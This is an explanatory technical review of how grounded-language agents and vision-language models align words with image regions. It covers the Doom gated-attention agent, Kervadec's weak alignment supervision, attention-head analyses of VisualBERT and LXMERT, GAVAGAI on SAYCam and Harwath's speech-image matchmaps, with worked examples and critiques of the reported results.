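The answer loss also ties channels to words, because the score for "red" comes only from the "red" channel. If the "red" and "green" channels were swapped in the keycard example, the agent would answer "green" and training would correct it.

In an ordinary network, the order of the channels is arbitrary, because the next layer's weights can be reordered to match. In this agent, the next steps have no weights that could be reordered this way. The first gate switches on channel 17 whenever word 17 occurs, and channel 17 can only raise the score of answer 17. Chaplot and colleagues say that this design forces the network to encode the information it needs about a word in that word's channel.

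Training "without labels" means training without masks, but it still includes a strong built-in constraint. The tasks nearly require the channels to align with words, since the agent could hardly find torches if its "torch" channel didn't distinguish them from other things. This makes the alignment less surprising, but it also makes high accuracy on the tasks evidence of alignment.

The constraint determines which word a channel corresponds to, but not how well the channel outlines the object. A "torch" channel that was active only on the flame, or on the patch of floor below, could guide the agent just as well. Answering questions limits where the channel can be active a little, because the attention has to fall where the colour is visible.

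### Adding grid-shaped labels

In the version with labels, Chaplot and colleagues gave each channel a target map the same size as the channel. The target for "red" is 1 at every position where something red is visible and 0 elsewhere. They added a cross-entropy loss to training, which is large when the channel differs greatly from the target. If the target is (1, 0, 0) and the channel is (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.8 − ln 0.9, or 0.43; a perfect match would give 0. Researchers have since added related losses to transformers.

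These labels are coarse. Using the layer sizes in the appendix and assuming no padding, a 168 by 300 pixel image gives a grid of 9 by 17 positions, so a label shows roughly where a torch is but little of its shape. "Smallest" and "largest" get no labels because they describe an object only in comparison with others.

The table shows accuracy on the test instructions and questions. The "Text only" agent gets no image. The last column gives the best score, with or without labels, among the five other models that receive the image. One of these receives only the image, and the other four combine text and image using methods from earlier work.

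| Setting and task | With labels | Without labels | Text only | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, instructions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Easy, questions | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Hard, instructions | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Hard, questions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The agent without labels follows instructions well in both the Easy and Hard settings. In the Hard setting it scored 0.04 higher than the agent with labels, but the difference may be noise, since Chaplot and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs. In the Easy setting, the full agent, trained on both tasks, reached 0.86, while the agent trained on instructions alone reached 0.63, so knowledge of "red" and "pillar" must have carried over from the questions.

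The agent was weak on questions in the Hard setting. Without labels, it scored 0.38, only 0.05 above an agent that cannot see. With labels, it scored 0.59. It had learned its training tasks well enough. The 2020 conference version of *Embodied Multimodal Multitask Learning* reports a training accuracy of 0.85 without labels and 0.90 with them. But the agent failed to transfer "blue" and "torch" to questions. The fault may lie in the channels for these words or in the second gate, which had never received a question containing either of them.

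In Chaplot and colleagues' table, labels raised test accuracy in 14 of 24 comparisons, lowered it in nine and made no difference in one. The comparisons cover the six models that receive the image, each given two tests in two settings. With labels, one of the adapted question-answering models fell from 0.29 to 0.11 on Hard instructions. These results contradict the paper's claim, repeated in the 2020 version, that labels led to better performance for all models. The claim is closer to the truth for accuracy during training, where most models that receive the image gained or stayed level.

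The label-free agent did less well in another environment, a simulated house with six kinds of furniture and appliances, where Chaplot and colleagues ran the experiment only without labels. Its accuracy on instructions was 0.99 in training but 0.47 on the test, compared with 0.37 on the test for the best of the other models. Its accuracy on questions was 0.89 in training but 0.29 on the test, which had just two questions. The text-only agent scored 0.23 on that test. The label-free agent learned its tasks in the house without learning words that it could use freely in new sentences.

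### Seven channels in one frame

Chaplot and colleagues also compare the channels with the labels directly. A figure shows one frame from the game. For each of seven words, it also shows the label and the matching channel from the agents trained with and without labels. They conclude that words and objects are properly aligned even in the agent trained without labels.

This is the paper's only direct comparison of channels and labels, and it has no score. The labels cover whole frames and are the same size as the channels, so computing an average IoU for each word over thousands of frames would have been easy. One frame is little evidence of how often a channel is wrong, and it may not even distinguish the words. If the only red object in view is also the only torch, a channel for red things and a channel for torches look the same.

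To fill this gap, one could score every channel against every word's label over many frames, for both the trained agent and one with random weights. A well-aligned agent would score highest where the channel and the label belong to the same word. The project page of *Embodied Multimodal Multitask Learning* has more frames than the paper, in videos of the label-free agent in the Hard setting with the labels displayed for reference, but the videos include no scores. The 2020 version of the paper omits the figure.

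No label exists for "smallest", one of the seven words, so at most six rows allow a comparison. Chaplot and colleagues nevertheless read the row for "smallest" as evidence that both agents compare objects by size and detect the smallest in that channel.

The layer sizes make this reading doubtful. The three convolutional layers have square filters of width 8, 4 and 3, with strides of 4, 2 and 2, so each value in a channel depends on a patch of only 36 by 36 pixels. A channel cannot compare two objects that are further apart than that, but it can give a higher value to things that look like typically small objects.

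Suppose that the "smallest" channel assigns a score of 3 to any skull key, 2 to any armor and 0 to any pillar. With all three in view, the softmax gives the key 0.71 of the weight, the armor 0.26 and the pillar 0.04. When the key leaves the view, the armor gets the most weight. Chaplot and colleagues describe a similar episode. Asked for the smallest blue object, the agent attended to a yellow skull key, then to armor once the key was out of sight, and finally to a blue skull key. If the channel works this way, it holds only a rough ranking by appearance, and the softmax does the comparison. Testing the agent with a very large skull key beside a very small suit of armor would show whether the channel uses this ranking or compares the objects' actual sizes.

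### Training the agent without some of its parts

Chaplot and colleagues tested each part of the design by leaving it out and training a new agent. They call these tests ablations, but they differ from setting a channel to zero in a finished network, because a new agent can learn to make up for the missing part. All the results are from the Easy setting.

| Agent | Instructions, no labels | Questions, no labels | Instructions, labels | Questions, labels |
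|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Without the first gate | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Without spatial attention | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Without the second gate | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Trained on one task only | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.34 |

The second gate matters for questions but hardly at all for instructions. As the keycard example shows, without this gate the agent cannot tell whether the question asks for a colour or a type of object.

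Without the first gate, accuracy on instructions fell to chance, even with labels. The labels presumably still trained the "torch" channel to follow torches, so this agent had channels that matched their words but didn't benefit from them. This doesn't show that the agent needs aligned channels. If the rest of the design stayed the same, removing the gate also meant that the attention map no longer depended on the sentence, and the agent could learn its target only through the answer scores.

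The score in the last row also needs careful interpretation. The agent trained only on instructions, but with labels, reached 0.91. As Chaplot and colleagues acknowledge, its labels included maps for "red" and "pillar". The agent had never read these words in an instruction, but it had been trained on maps of exactly where red things and pillars were, and the first gate selected the channels for those words.

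### Plugging in channels from outside

That result led Chaplot and colleagues to try adding channels from outside the agent. They trained an agent with "red" and "pillar" left out of both the instructions and the labels. They then took two separate object detectors, one for red things and one for pillars, shrank their outputs to the size of the grid, and added those outputs as new channels. They also added the two words to the vocabulary, so that "red" would switch on the first new channel and "pillar" the second. The agent received no further training.

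| Instruction | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the pillar | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Go to the red object | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Go to the red pillar | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Go to the tall or short pillar | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Go to the pillar of a known colour | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Go to the known object that is red | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Go to the largest or smallest red object | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Go to the tall or short red pillar | 0.99 | 0.88 |

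When the researchers changed the channels, the agent's behaviour changed as they had predicted. This is better evidence that the agent uses its channels than the picture of seven words, which shows only that some channels resemble some labels. The first three rows are the most convincing because their instructions contain no familiar words, so the agent could find a pillar only by following the new channel.

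Part of the result follows from the design, because the agent adds up all the channels that are switched on. The part that chooses actions gets no information about which channel a high value came from, so a new channel will work if its values have the same scale as the old ones and mark objects the same way. The experiment therefore shows how the agent uses a map of pillars once it has one, but not that it would form such a map by itself.

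It also matters that this agent had labels for its other words, because training on them pushed its channels toward 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, much like a detector's output. In an agent trained without labels, the "torch" channel might be active only on flames or have a quite different range, so a detector's map might not be compatible. Chaplot and colleagues don't report this experiment for a label-free agent, but it would be a good test of whether such an agent marks whole objects or only parts that happen to be useful.

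The 2020 version extends the approach to "left of", "right of" and "not". To find what is to the left of a torch, the agent has to look beside the torch rather than at it. With such sentences added, the original design's accuracy was only 0.48 on instructions and 0.44 on questions. Chaplot and colleagues therefore trained a small convolutional network for each relation that takes one word's channel and returns a changed map. They told the agent which word each relation applied to. Accuracy rose to 0.97 on instructions and 0.64 on questions.

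They then combined the relations with outside detectors for "red" and "pillar". Accuracy was 0.91 for "the object that is not a pillar", 0.96 for a known object to the left of the red one, and 0.95 for the red object to the right of the pillar. The network for "left of" had been trained on the agent's own channels and still worked on a detector's map, so the two kinds of map must be similar enough to be interchangeable, at least in the Easy setting and after training with labels.

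### Agents without a channel for each word

Two earlier agents learned to connect words with channels under weaker constraints. Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017) introduced the gate in *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, using an agent whose only task was to follow instructions in similar Doom rooms. The agent has 64 channels, none assigned to a particular word. A recurrent network reads the instruction and another layer computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel, so the agent has to learn which channels to open for each instruction.

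Trained without location labels, the agent scored 0.83 on familiar instructions and 0.73 on new combinations of familiar words in the hardest setting. A version that concatenated the numbers from text and image scored 0.24 and 0.12.

Chaplot and colleagues plotted the 64 weights for many instructions. Weight 36 was high for instructions about pillars, weight 18 for those about armor and weight 8 for those about skull keys. Nothing in the design reserved a channel for pillars, so finding one here is more interesting than finding one in the 2019 agent. No weight was high for all the instructions that said only "object", which suggests that the agent didn't treat "object" as a type of its own.

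But the plot shows the weights computed from the sentence, not the channels computed from the image. Weight 36 shows that the agent uses channel 36 when the sentence contains "pillar". The channel might respond to pillars, to anything tall and narrow, or to the edges of large objects. Plotting channel 36 on images with and without pillars, and scoring it against labels, would have shown which.

The 2019 comparison also included a model with this design, which had to learn both tasks. With labels, it reached only 0.35 on Easy instructions and 0.24 on Easy questions. The labels trained its image channels for "red" and "pillar" as they did in the one-channel-per-word agent, so poor channels probably don't explain the low scores. More likely, the recurrent network had not learned to open the right channel because it had never received an instruction containing "red". In the newer agent, the first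 gate opens the right channel without any learning.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2018), in *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World*, showed that an agent can use words learned in one task in another without having one channel per word. Their agent moves on a 7-by-7 grid, seen from above, where it follows commands and answers questions. The world has 119 kinds of object, and the vocabulary has 185 words. Like the Doom agent, it learns from rewards and correct answers, with no masks.

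Every word has a vector with one number per channel, which the agent uses as a detector. To look for apples, it multiplies the channel values at each position by the matching numbers in the vector for "apple" and adds up the products. If a position has the values (2, 1) and the vector is (0.5, 1), the score is 2. All the channels can contribute to every word's score. For questions, a mask computed from the sentence first multiplies each channel by a weight between 0 and 1, so with a mask of (1, 0) the score would be 1.

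The agent uses the same word vectors to locate things and to choose answers. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues removed half of the object words from all commands and questions and let them appear only as answers. On test sentences with these words, the agent reached the right place 85.2% of the time and answered 97.7% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% and 99.7% when no words were held out. With 90% of the object words removed, the figures were about 60% and 83%. The shared representation of each word apparently made this transfer possible, and the Doom agent has such a representation in the form of a shared channel.

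In the flat world, the agent never has to work out where an object ends. The layers of the network divide the image into a 13 by 13 grid of blocks that match the squares of the map, with the agent at the centre. Each position in a channel therefore covers exactly one square and at most one object.

Yu and colleagues computed the mask for 10,000 questions, sorted the questions into 134 groups by answer and measured how much the masks differed between groups. The groups fell into three clusters, for colours, objects and spatial relations. They infer that the network organises its channels by the kind of property each channel describes.

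That goes a little beyond the evidence. Questions about colour are worded similarly, so masks computed from the wording would form clusters whatever the channels contained. The masks probably do select something relevant, because the agent is highly accurate even though it has to answer "red" to one question and "watermelon" to another about the same square. A direct test would be to ask for an object's name while applying the mask from a question about colour. If the selected channels hold colours, the agent should answer with the object's colour.

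## Adding word-object labels to the training of larger models

In the Doom agent, a fixed gate gives each word its own channel, which helps explain how the agent could follow instructions without location labels. Larger models have no such gate. If they connect the word "ball" with the part of the image that shows a ball, they have to learn this connection, which researchers call word-object alignment, in their attention layers or in the vectors those layers produce.

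Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2019), in *Weak Supervision helps Emergence of Word-Object Alignment and improves Vision-Language Tasks*, claim that word-object alignment does not necessarily emerge when a model trains only on its tasks, and that adding labels for alignment improves the model's answers. Their experiments support the second claim much better than the first.

### A soft target for every word

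Their model relies on an object detector, a separate network that draws boxes around things in a photograph and names them. The detector supplies 36 boxes per image, each with a vector describing its contents. Words and boxes first go through separate transformer layers, nine for the words and five for the boxes. They then attend to each other in five further layers, each with 12 attention heads. This is a two-stream design, whereas single-stream models put words and boxes through the same layers from the start.

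The version without the new labels, which connect words in the sentence to boxes, learns from four tasks: filling in hidden words, filling in hidden objects, judging whether a sentence fits an image, and answering questions. None of these tasks specifies which box a word refers to. This version still depends on other labels indirectly, because the detector provides the boxes and its class names serve as the correct answers for hidden objects.

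Kervadec and colleagues added a small module at the end of the network. It computes a score for word i and box j from their output vectors,

A(i, j) = sᵢ · oⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the vectors. The module keeps the three highest scores for each word, and a softmax turns them into shares.

The target for these shares is graded rather than yes or no, because the detector's boxes rarely coincide with the annotated ones and the detector may miss an object altogether. The target is the average of two measures, each scaled to add up to one over the boxes. The first is the IoU between the annotated box and each detected box. The second is the similarity between the word and the detector's description of each box, with a weight of 3/4 on the class ("ball") and 1/4 on the attribute ("red"). The similarities come from GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text.

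Here is an invented example for the word "ball" in an image with three detected boxes.

| Detected box | IoU with the annotated ball | Word similarity | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Frisbee | 0 | 0.4 | 0.13 |

The frisbee gets a share although it is far from the ball, because the two words have similar vectors. The target therefore contains some information about language as well as location.

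The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which sums target × ln(target / prediction) over the boxes and is zero when the prediction matches the target. If the model predicts shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.06. If it predicts 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, giving the frisbee the largest share, the loss is 0.98.

The training data consist of 9.18 million pairs of an image and a caption or question. About 6 million of these pairs have location labels. Some labels come from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs in which boxes mark what the important words refer to. Since GQA makes up only 12% of the data, Kervadec and colleagues added descriptions of image regions from Visual Genome, another collection, joining up to three into one sentence. They call the supervision weak because the targets are approximate.

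### How much the labels helped

Kervadec and colleagues trained the model with and without the alignment loss to measure its effect. They tested both versions on GQA and NLVR2. In NLVR2, the model classifies a sentence about two photographs as true or false. GQA's consistency score measures whether a model's answers to related questions agree.

| Test | Without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---|---|
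| GQA, accuracy | 54.9% | 60.5% |
| GQA, consistency | 79.5% | 89.7% |
| NLVR2, accuracy | 74.5% | 75.5% |

The labels clearly helped on GQA. The gain on NLVR2 was small, and the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, although the gain was similar on the part of the test that corrects for visual biases (73.1% to 74.5%). The labels may have helped more on GQA partly because some of them come from GQA's own training questions, while NLVR2 was new to the model until a short final round of training.

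The 5.6-point gain on GQA from the labels looks less impressive next to LXMERT, a similar two-stream model that was almost as accurate (60.3%) without the alignment loss. LXMERT had extra training on GQA after its general training, though, which Kervadec and colleagues' model did not. Their paper also doesn't test the two halves of the target separately, so part of the gain could come from the word similarities rather than the boxes.

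Location labels helped another model less. In *Attending Self-Attention*, Samaran, Garcia and colleagues (2021) further trained VL-BERT, a single-stream model, on about 32,000 images with pairs of phrases that refer to the same thing. They added location labels either through a module at the output, much as Kervadec and colleagues did, or directly to the attention heads, by rewarding each head for attending from a word to that word's box.

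On questions about images, accuracy was 66.7% with and without the output module. On a test of finding the object that a phrase describes, the module lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 66.0%, while labels on the attention heads raised it to 70.0%. The original VL-BERT, without this extra training, did best on both tests, at 67.7% and 71.6%. Samaran and colleagues suspect that the model forgot some of what it had learned earlier and that they had too little labelled data. Their results show that location labels can fail to help, but don't contradict the gain on GQA, which came from far more labels and from training that included them from the start.

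### How a sum over heads can hide a match

The labels may have improved the model's answers by strengthening an alignment it already had, so the improvement does not show that alignment was absent without them. Kervadec and colleagues base their claim that alignment does not emerge on pictures of attention. They added up the attention maps of the 12 heads in the fourth of the five layers that connect words and boxes, and compared the models trained with and without the loss on a few examples. Words attended strongly to the boxes they named in the model trained with the loss, while all the words attended to roughly the same boxes in the other model.

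Adding up the heads can produce such a picture even if one head is well aligned. Suppose a layer has three heads and the image shows a dog, a ball and grass. The first head attends to the object the word names, the second to the other object in the sentence, and the third to the grass.

| Word | Head | Dog | Ball | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "dog" | 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
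| "dog" | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "dog" | Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "ball" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "ball" | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "ball" | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "ball" | Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The sums are completely flat, although head 1 finds the right object for both words.

With 12 heads and 36 boxes, one head's match between a word and its object would stay visible in the summed attention if the other heads spread their weight evenly. If one head puts 0.65 of its weight on the dog and the other 11 are uniform, the dog's sum is 0.96 and that of every other box is 0.32. The match is harder to see if the other 11 heads each put half their weight on a person in the foreground, whatever the word. The person's sum is then 5.51, the dog's 0.81 and that of each remaining box 0.17. On a colour scale that runs up to 5.51, the dog hardly stands out, and every word seems to attend to the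 person. This resembles what Kervadec and colleagues describe, though we can't tell from their pictures whether this is the reason.

More recent models can concentrate their alignment in very few heads. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that three heads out of thousands were enough to locate objects competitively. The alignment can still be visible when all the heads are combined. In the examples in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), the average over all heads falls on the named object, but it largely loses this focus when the researchers leave out a small set of heads.

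Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that a complex network can represent relations in various layers, so a model may not need exact alignment in the layer they examined. They still consider some form of alignment essential for these tasks, and they reasonably looked for it where the model's design made it most natural to expect. But if alignment is essential, a model trained without the labels that answers more than half of GQA's questions correctly probably has some. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that alignment was not visible in one layer's summed attention.

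### Heads examined one at a time

At about the same time, Li, Yatskar and colleagues (2019) were also examining single heads. Their paper, *VisualBERT*, introduced a single-stream model with 12 layers of 12 heads, trained on captioned photographs. They treated each of the 144 heads as a simple classifier that assigns a word to the box receiving most of its attention.

A shorter version of the analysis, *What Does BERT with Vision Look At?* (2020), gives exact figures for Flickr30K Entities, a set of captions in which annotators linked phrases to boxes in the images. A head's choice counted as correct if its box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated one. The best head was right 50.8% of the time, compared with 17.3% for always choosing the box in which the detector had most confidence. The most accurate heads were in the higher layers.

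VisualBERT had received no labels linking words to boxes, so this result is good evidence that alignment can emerge from captions once a detector has supplied the boxes. But the result is well below the 70.4% that the model reached when Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on Flickr30K's labels.

Some of the accurate heads direct little attention to the image. The test ignored attention to words, so a head could score well with 90% of its weight on other words and most of the remaining 10% on the correct box. Such a head would contribute very little to a map summed over all the heads. Its low weight on the image also makes it unclear how much image information the model gets through that head.

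VisualBERT is a single-stream model, so the result may not carry over to a two-stream one. Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Behind the Scene*, studied both kinds, including LXMERT, which is close to Kervadec and colleagues' design. They measured the attention between each phrase and its box, took the head with the highest average, and compared that average with the attention between randomly paired phrases and boxes.

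Cao and colleagues found that, for phrases about people, LXMERT's boxes attended to the matching phrase with a weight of 0.145, compared with 0.056 for a random one. From phrase to box, the weights were 0.063 and 0.057, so there was hardly any sign of a match. This agrees, even for single heads, with what Kervadec and colleagues describe for attention from words to boxes, although the same kind of model did show a match from boxes to words.

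Cao and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to decide, from the attention weights of all 144 heads, whether a given phrase and box belong together. It was right 53.7% of the time for LXMERT and 52.0% for the single-stream model UNITER, where guessing would give 50%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 50.8% for VisualBERT's best head, because the tasks differ. A head is counted as right if it gives the right box more weight than the other boxes in the same image. For a yes-or-no decision, the weights also have to be comparable between images. If the right box gets 0.05 in one image and a wrong box gets 0.2 in another, no single threshold classifies both correctly, even if the right box gets the most weight in each image.

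Alignment might also show outside attention. In *Improving Pre-trained Vision-and-Language Embeddings for Phrase Grounding*, Dou and Peng (2021) compared the vectors of phrases and boxes. For each phrase, they chose the box whose vector had the highest dot product with the phrase's vector. They also trained a linear probe on the same vectors, using location labels. All the models had learned from the same captions.

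| Model | Design | Dot product | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | two-stream | 13.6% | 33.3% |
| ViLBERT | two-stream | 14.5% | 42.1% |
| VisualBERT | single-stream | 33.3% | 43.9% |

In ViLBERT, the probe located phrases almost as well as in VisualBERT, but the dot product did much worse. Dou and Peng suggest that two-stream models are less likely to learn matching vectors because their top layers for text and image don't share weights. The vectors can then contain information about the match that the dot product doesn't detect. A VisualBERT trained with location labels reached 71.0%, so none of these models had learned precise alignment from captions alone.

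These studies support a weaker version of Kervadec and colleagues' claim. Some alignment emerges without word-to-box labels, but in two-stream models it is faint or hard to read. A direct test would be to freeze the version of their model trained without the alignment loss, train only the small output module on the labels, and compare the result with that of a model with random weights.

### Rewarding alignment without location labels

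A researcher can also reward alignment without telling the model where anything is. *UNITER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) does this with optimal transport, a method that here distributes weights over pairs of words and boxes to make the weighted total of their distances as small as possible. The distance between a word and a box is small if their vectors are similar. An algorithm approximates the best distribution of weights, and training changes the vectors to reduce the total further. UNITER needs no labels linking words to boxes, although its detector had learned from annotated objects.

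Dou and Peng continued VisualBERT's training with four other objectives, using captions without phrase-to-box labels. Its accuracy on Flickr30K, measured with the dot product, rose from 34.5% to 62.1%. The most useful objective was predicting the detector's name for each box as a word, and leaving it out lowered accuracy to 50.2%. A name attached to a box is a location label, even if it comes from software, so the gain does not come from captions alone.

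*GAVAGAI* (Pal, Banerjee and Pani, 2026) removed the detector as well. It trained a captioning model on 64.5 hours of video from one child in SAYCam, a dataset recorded with head-mounted cameras worn by infants. The model is given a frame and learns to predict, word by word, what the caregiver is saying. The title is a foreign word from an example by the philosopher Quine, in which a linguist hears it as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "white" or "running".

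They argue that a captioning loss puts no direct pressure on a model to connect words with regions, because no term in the loss represents that connection. Suppose the caregiver says "look at the ball", and the model gives "ball" a probability of 0.5 after the first three words. The loss for that word is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, whether the model relied on the ball, on the playroom around it or on the fact that "ball" often follows "look at the". Finding the ball may help the model predict the word, which creates indirect pressure, but any other clue that predicts the word equally well lowers the loss by the same amount.

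Pal and colleagues therefore added an assignment problem similar to UNITER's. Their main change is an extra option called NOTHING, for words that don't refer to anything visible. In "are you hungry, there is the ball", for example, only "ball" names something in view. Words without a visible referent are common in speech to infants, and the researchers estimate that they make up 74% of the content words in their recordings.

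Suppose a model without the NOTHING option has to assign "hungry" to one of two regions, a hand with a score of 1 and a ball with a score of 0. A softmax gives the hand 0.73 and the ball 0.27. Training then pulls the vectors for "hungry" and the hand closer together, although the word has nothing to do with hands. Adding NOTHING with a score of 3 gives it 0.84 and leaves the hand 0.11 and the ball 0.04, so the pull is much weaker.

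The second change is a limit on the total weight that a region can receive in one scene. Without it, things nearly always in view, such as hands and the floor, can become linked to many unrelated words. The limit is lower for regions that appear often. Pal and colleagues compare it to mutual exclusivity, a child's tendency to give a new word to an object that doesn't have a name yet, but in practice it seems to help mainly by restricting common regions. Accuracy on SAYCam was 41.5% without any limit, 43.1% with the same limit for every region, and 48.7% with limits that depended on frequency.

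The full loss is the captioning loss plus 0.1 times the total cost of the assignment.

### From simulated scenes to a child's recordings

Before using real video, Pal and colleagues tested the method on simulated scenes with 60 possible objects and five content words per scene. The share of words that named nothing was 20% in the clean setting, 50% in the moderate one and 80% in the realistic one. For SAYCam, the model had to choose which of four pictures matched a word, so guessing gives 25%. IoU measures the overlap between the region the model selected and a box drawn by annotators.

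| Training | Clean | Moderate | Realistic | SAYCam accuracy | SAYCam IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning only | 0.392 | 0.242 | 0.058 | 32.4% | 0.18 |
| Every word forced onto a region | 0.650 | 0.358 | 0.000 | 28.1% | 0.14 |
| With NOTHING | 0.658 | 0.358 | 0.017 | 41.5% | 0.29 |
| With NOTHING and limits | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.075 | 48.7% | 0.38 |

Under realistic noise, the full method found the right object for 7.5% of words, compared with 5.8% for captioning alone. Guessing among 60 objects would be right 1.7% of the time. The gain over captioning alone is larger than the variation between the three runs, but very small.

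The SAYCam results are much better. They match the simulation only in part, although Pal and colleagues say that they match it. In both, forcing every word onto a region did worst and the full method did best. But adding NOTHING without the limits did worse than captioning alone in the realistic simulation and clearly better on SAYCam, where nearly as many words named nothing. The simulation may therefore lack something that helps on real video. Unlike the simulation results, the SAYCam figures include no measure of variation between runs.

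The added objective does not use human location labels. The regions come from the image-only encoder DINOv2, whose attention the researchers grouped into 12 regions per scene. Annotators drew boxes on 1,000 test scenes, but only for scoring. A person labeled 2,000 spoken words to train a filter that removes function words and filler, so the model gets some human help with language but none with location. The method keeps a running count of how often each word occurs with each category of region. The paper doesn't explain how the method sorts SAYCam's regions into categories, though grouping similar DINOv2 vectors would need no labels.

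The alignment in this model did not come from location labels, but the researchers rewarded it directly, so it did not emerge from the task alone. The comparison with captioning alone therefore depends on how they measured alignment. They score a word by its assignment to regions, which depends on the dot product between word and region vectors. The paper describes no other method for the captioning-only model, whose loss never trained that dot product. If Pal and colleagues scored that model the same way, 32.4% may underestimate what it had learned about words and objects. Testing its attention heads one at a time, as Li and colleagues did with VisualBERT, would show whether it had learned more than the score reflects.

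## Word-object alignment in models trained without location labels

Pal and colleagues' captioning model showed little alignment until they rewarded it. Other researchers have found that models trained without such a reward can also match words with the right parts of an image. They usually call these results unsupervised, or free of "grounding" supervision (grounding is the link between words and things), meaning that nobody marked where objects were during training. Labels can still enter in other ways. The image encoder may have learned from labelled photographs, the training text may contain box coordinates, and researchers may need annotations to find the heads they report.

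### A match score for every moment and position

Harwath, Recasens and colleagues (2018), in *Jointly Discovering Visual Objects and Spoken Words from Raw Sensory Input*, trained a model on 402,385 photographs, each with a recording of someone describing it. Recordings are harder to learn from than written captions because speech has no gaps between words and every speaker sounds different. But the speakers were describing a picture in front of them, so they used far fewer words that don't refer to anything visible than the speakers in Pal and colleagues' recordings.

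One convolutional network turns the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid with 1,024 channels. Another turns the recording into a sequence of moments, also with 1,024 channels. The model then compares every position with every moment,

M(p, t) = I(p) · A(t),

where I(p) is the image vector at position p and A(t) the speech vector at moment t. Harwath and colleagues call the result a matchmap. Adding up its values over the moments at which the speaker says "dog" gives a heatmap for that word.

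Training needs a single score for each image-caption pair, and the researchers tried three ways to compute it. Suppose an image has only three positions and its caption has two moments.

| | Dog | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "grass" | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first score averages all six values, which gives 1. The second takes the highest value at each moment and averages over the moments, (4 + 2)/2 = 3. The third takes the highest value at each position and averages over the positions, (4 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2. It is lower than the second because nobody mentions the sky, so that position adds 0 to the average.

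The loss compares the right pair with two wrong ones, the same image with another caption and the same caption with another image. Each wrong pair adds

max(0, wrong score − right score + 1).

If the correct pair scores 3 and a wrong pair scores 2.5, the wrong pair adds 0.5 to the loss. It adds nothing if it scores 2 or less. The loss doesn't measure whether the word "dog" is matched to the dog in the picture, although the second score is based on the assumption that each moment of speech belongs to one place in the picture.

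That second score worked best. Trained from random weights, the model ranked the right photograph in its top ten out of 1,000 for 31.4% of captions, compared with 1% by chance. To test how well the model located objects, Harwath and colleagues used photographs with pixel masks from ADE20k and 100 hand-picked word-object pairs. The table gives the average IoU between a word's thresholded heatmap and the object's mask.

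| Training score | Random starting weights | Image network pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all values | 0.164 | 0.197 |
| Best position per moment | 0.180 | 0.232 |
| Best moment per position | 0.161 | 0.186 |

The first row is the fairest test of whether the model learns location as a by-product. Averaging all the matchmap's values gives the same number as averaging each network's output and then taking the dot product of the two averages, so this score cannot reward the model for putting a word in the right place. The model still did almost as well with it.

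That could also mean 0.16 is easy to reach. The paper gives no chance level, and a mask that covers the whole picture has an IoU equal to the share of the picture the object fills, so a building that fills half the picture would give 0.5. The test also includes only images that contain the object. Scoring each object with the heatmap of a different word from the same caption would show how much of the IoU depends on the word.

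The results in the last column depend on labels, because the image network had already been trained on ImageNet's categories. This pretraining nearly doubled the model's retrieval score, from 31.4% to 60.4%. Only the results in the column with random starting weights show what the model learns from paired images and speech alone.

### One channel for each word, without a designer

In the Doom agent, the designers chose which channel represented "torch". The dot product in the matchmap constrains the channels less. It multiplies channel 17 of the image only by channel 17 of the speech, so both networks have to use that channel in compatible ways, but it does not determine what the channel represents.

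Harwath and colleagues examined the two sides separately. For each channel, they found the photographs that activated it most and the ADE20k objects in the active areas, then the spoken word that activated its counterpart most. They measured the agreement as

c = Σ wᵢ · sim(oᵢ, word).

Each oᵢ is an object class in the channel's top five images, and its weight wᵢ grows with the IoU between that class and the active area. The similarity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how close the word and the class are in WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a tree. In a made-up example, the word is "water", "sea" has a weight of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.9, and "boat" has a weight of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.4. Then c = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

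The channel for "building" scored 0.78 and the one for "water" 0.72. A channel whose word was "rock" scored 0.51, and its images showed mountains in general. The researchers treat a score above 0.6 as a sign that the model has learned the concept, but they call this threshold anecdotal. Any two physical objects share some ancestors in WordNet, so even mismatched pairs score above zero. Shuffling the words among the channels would have given a proper baseline.

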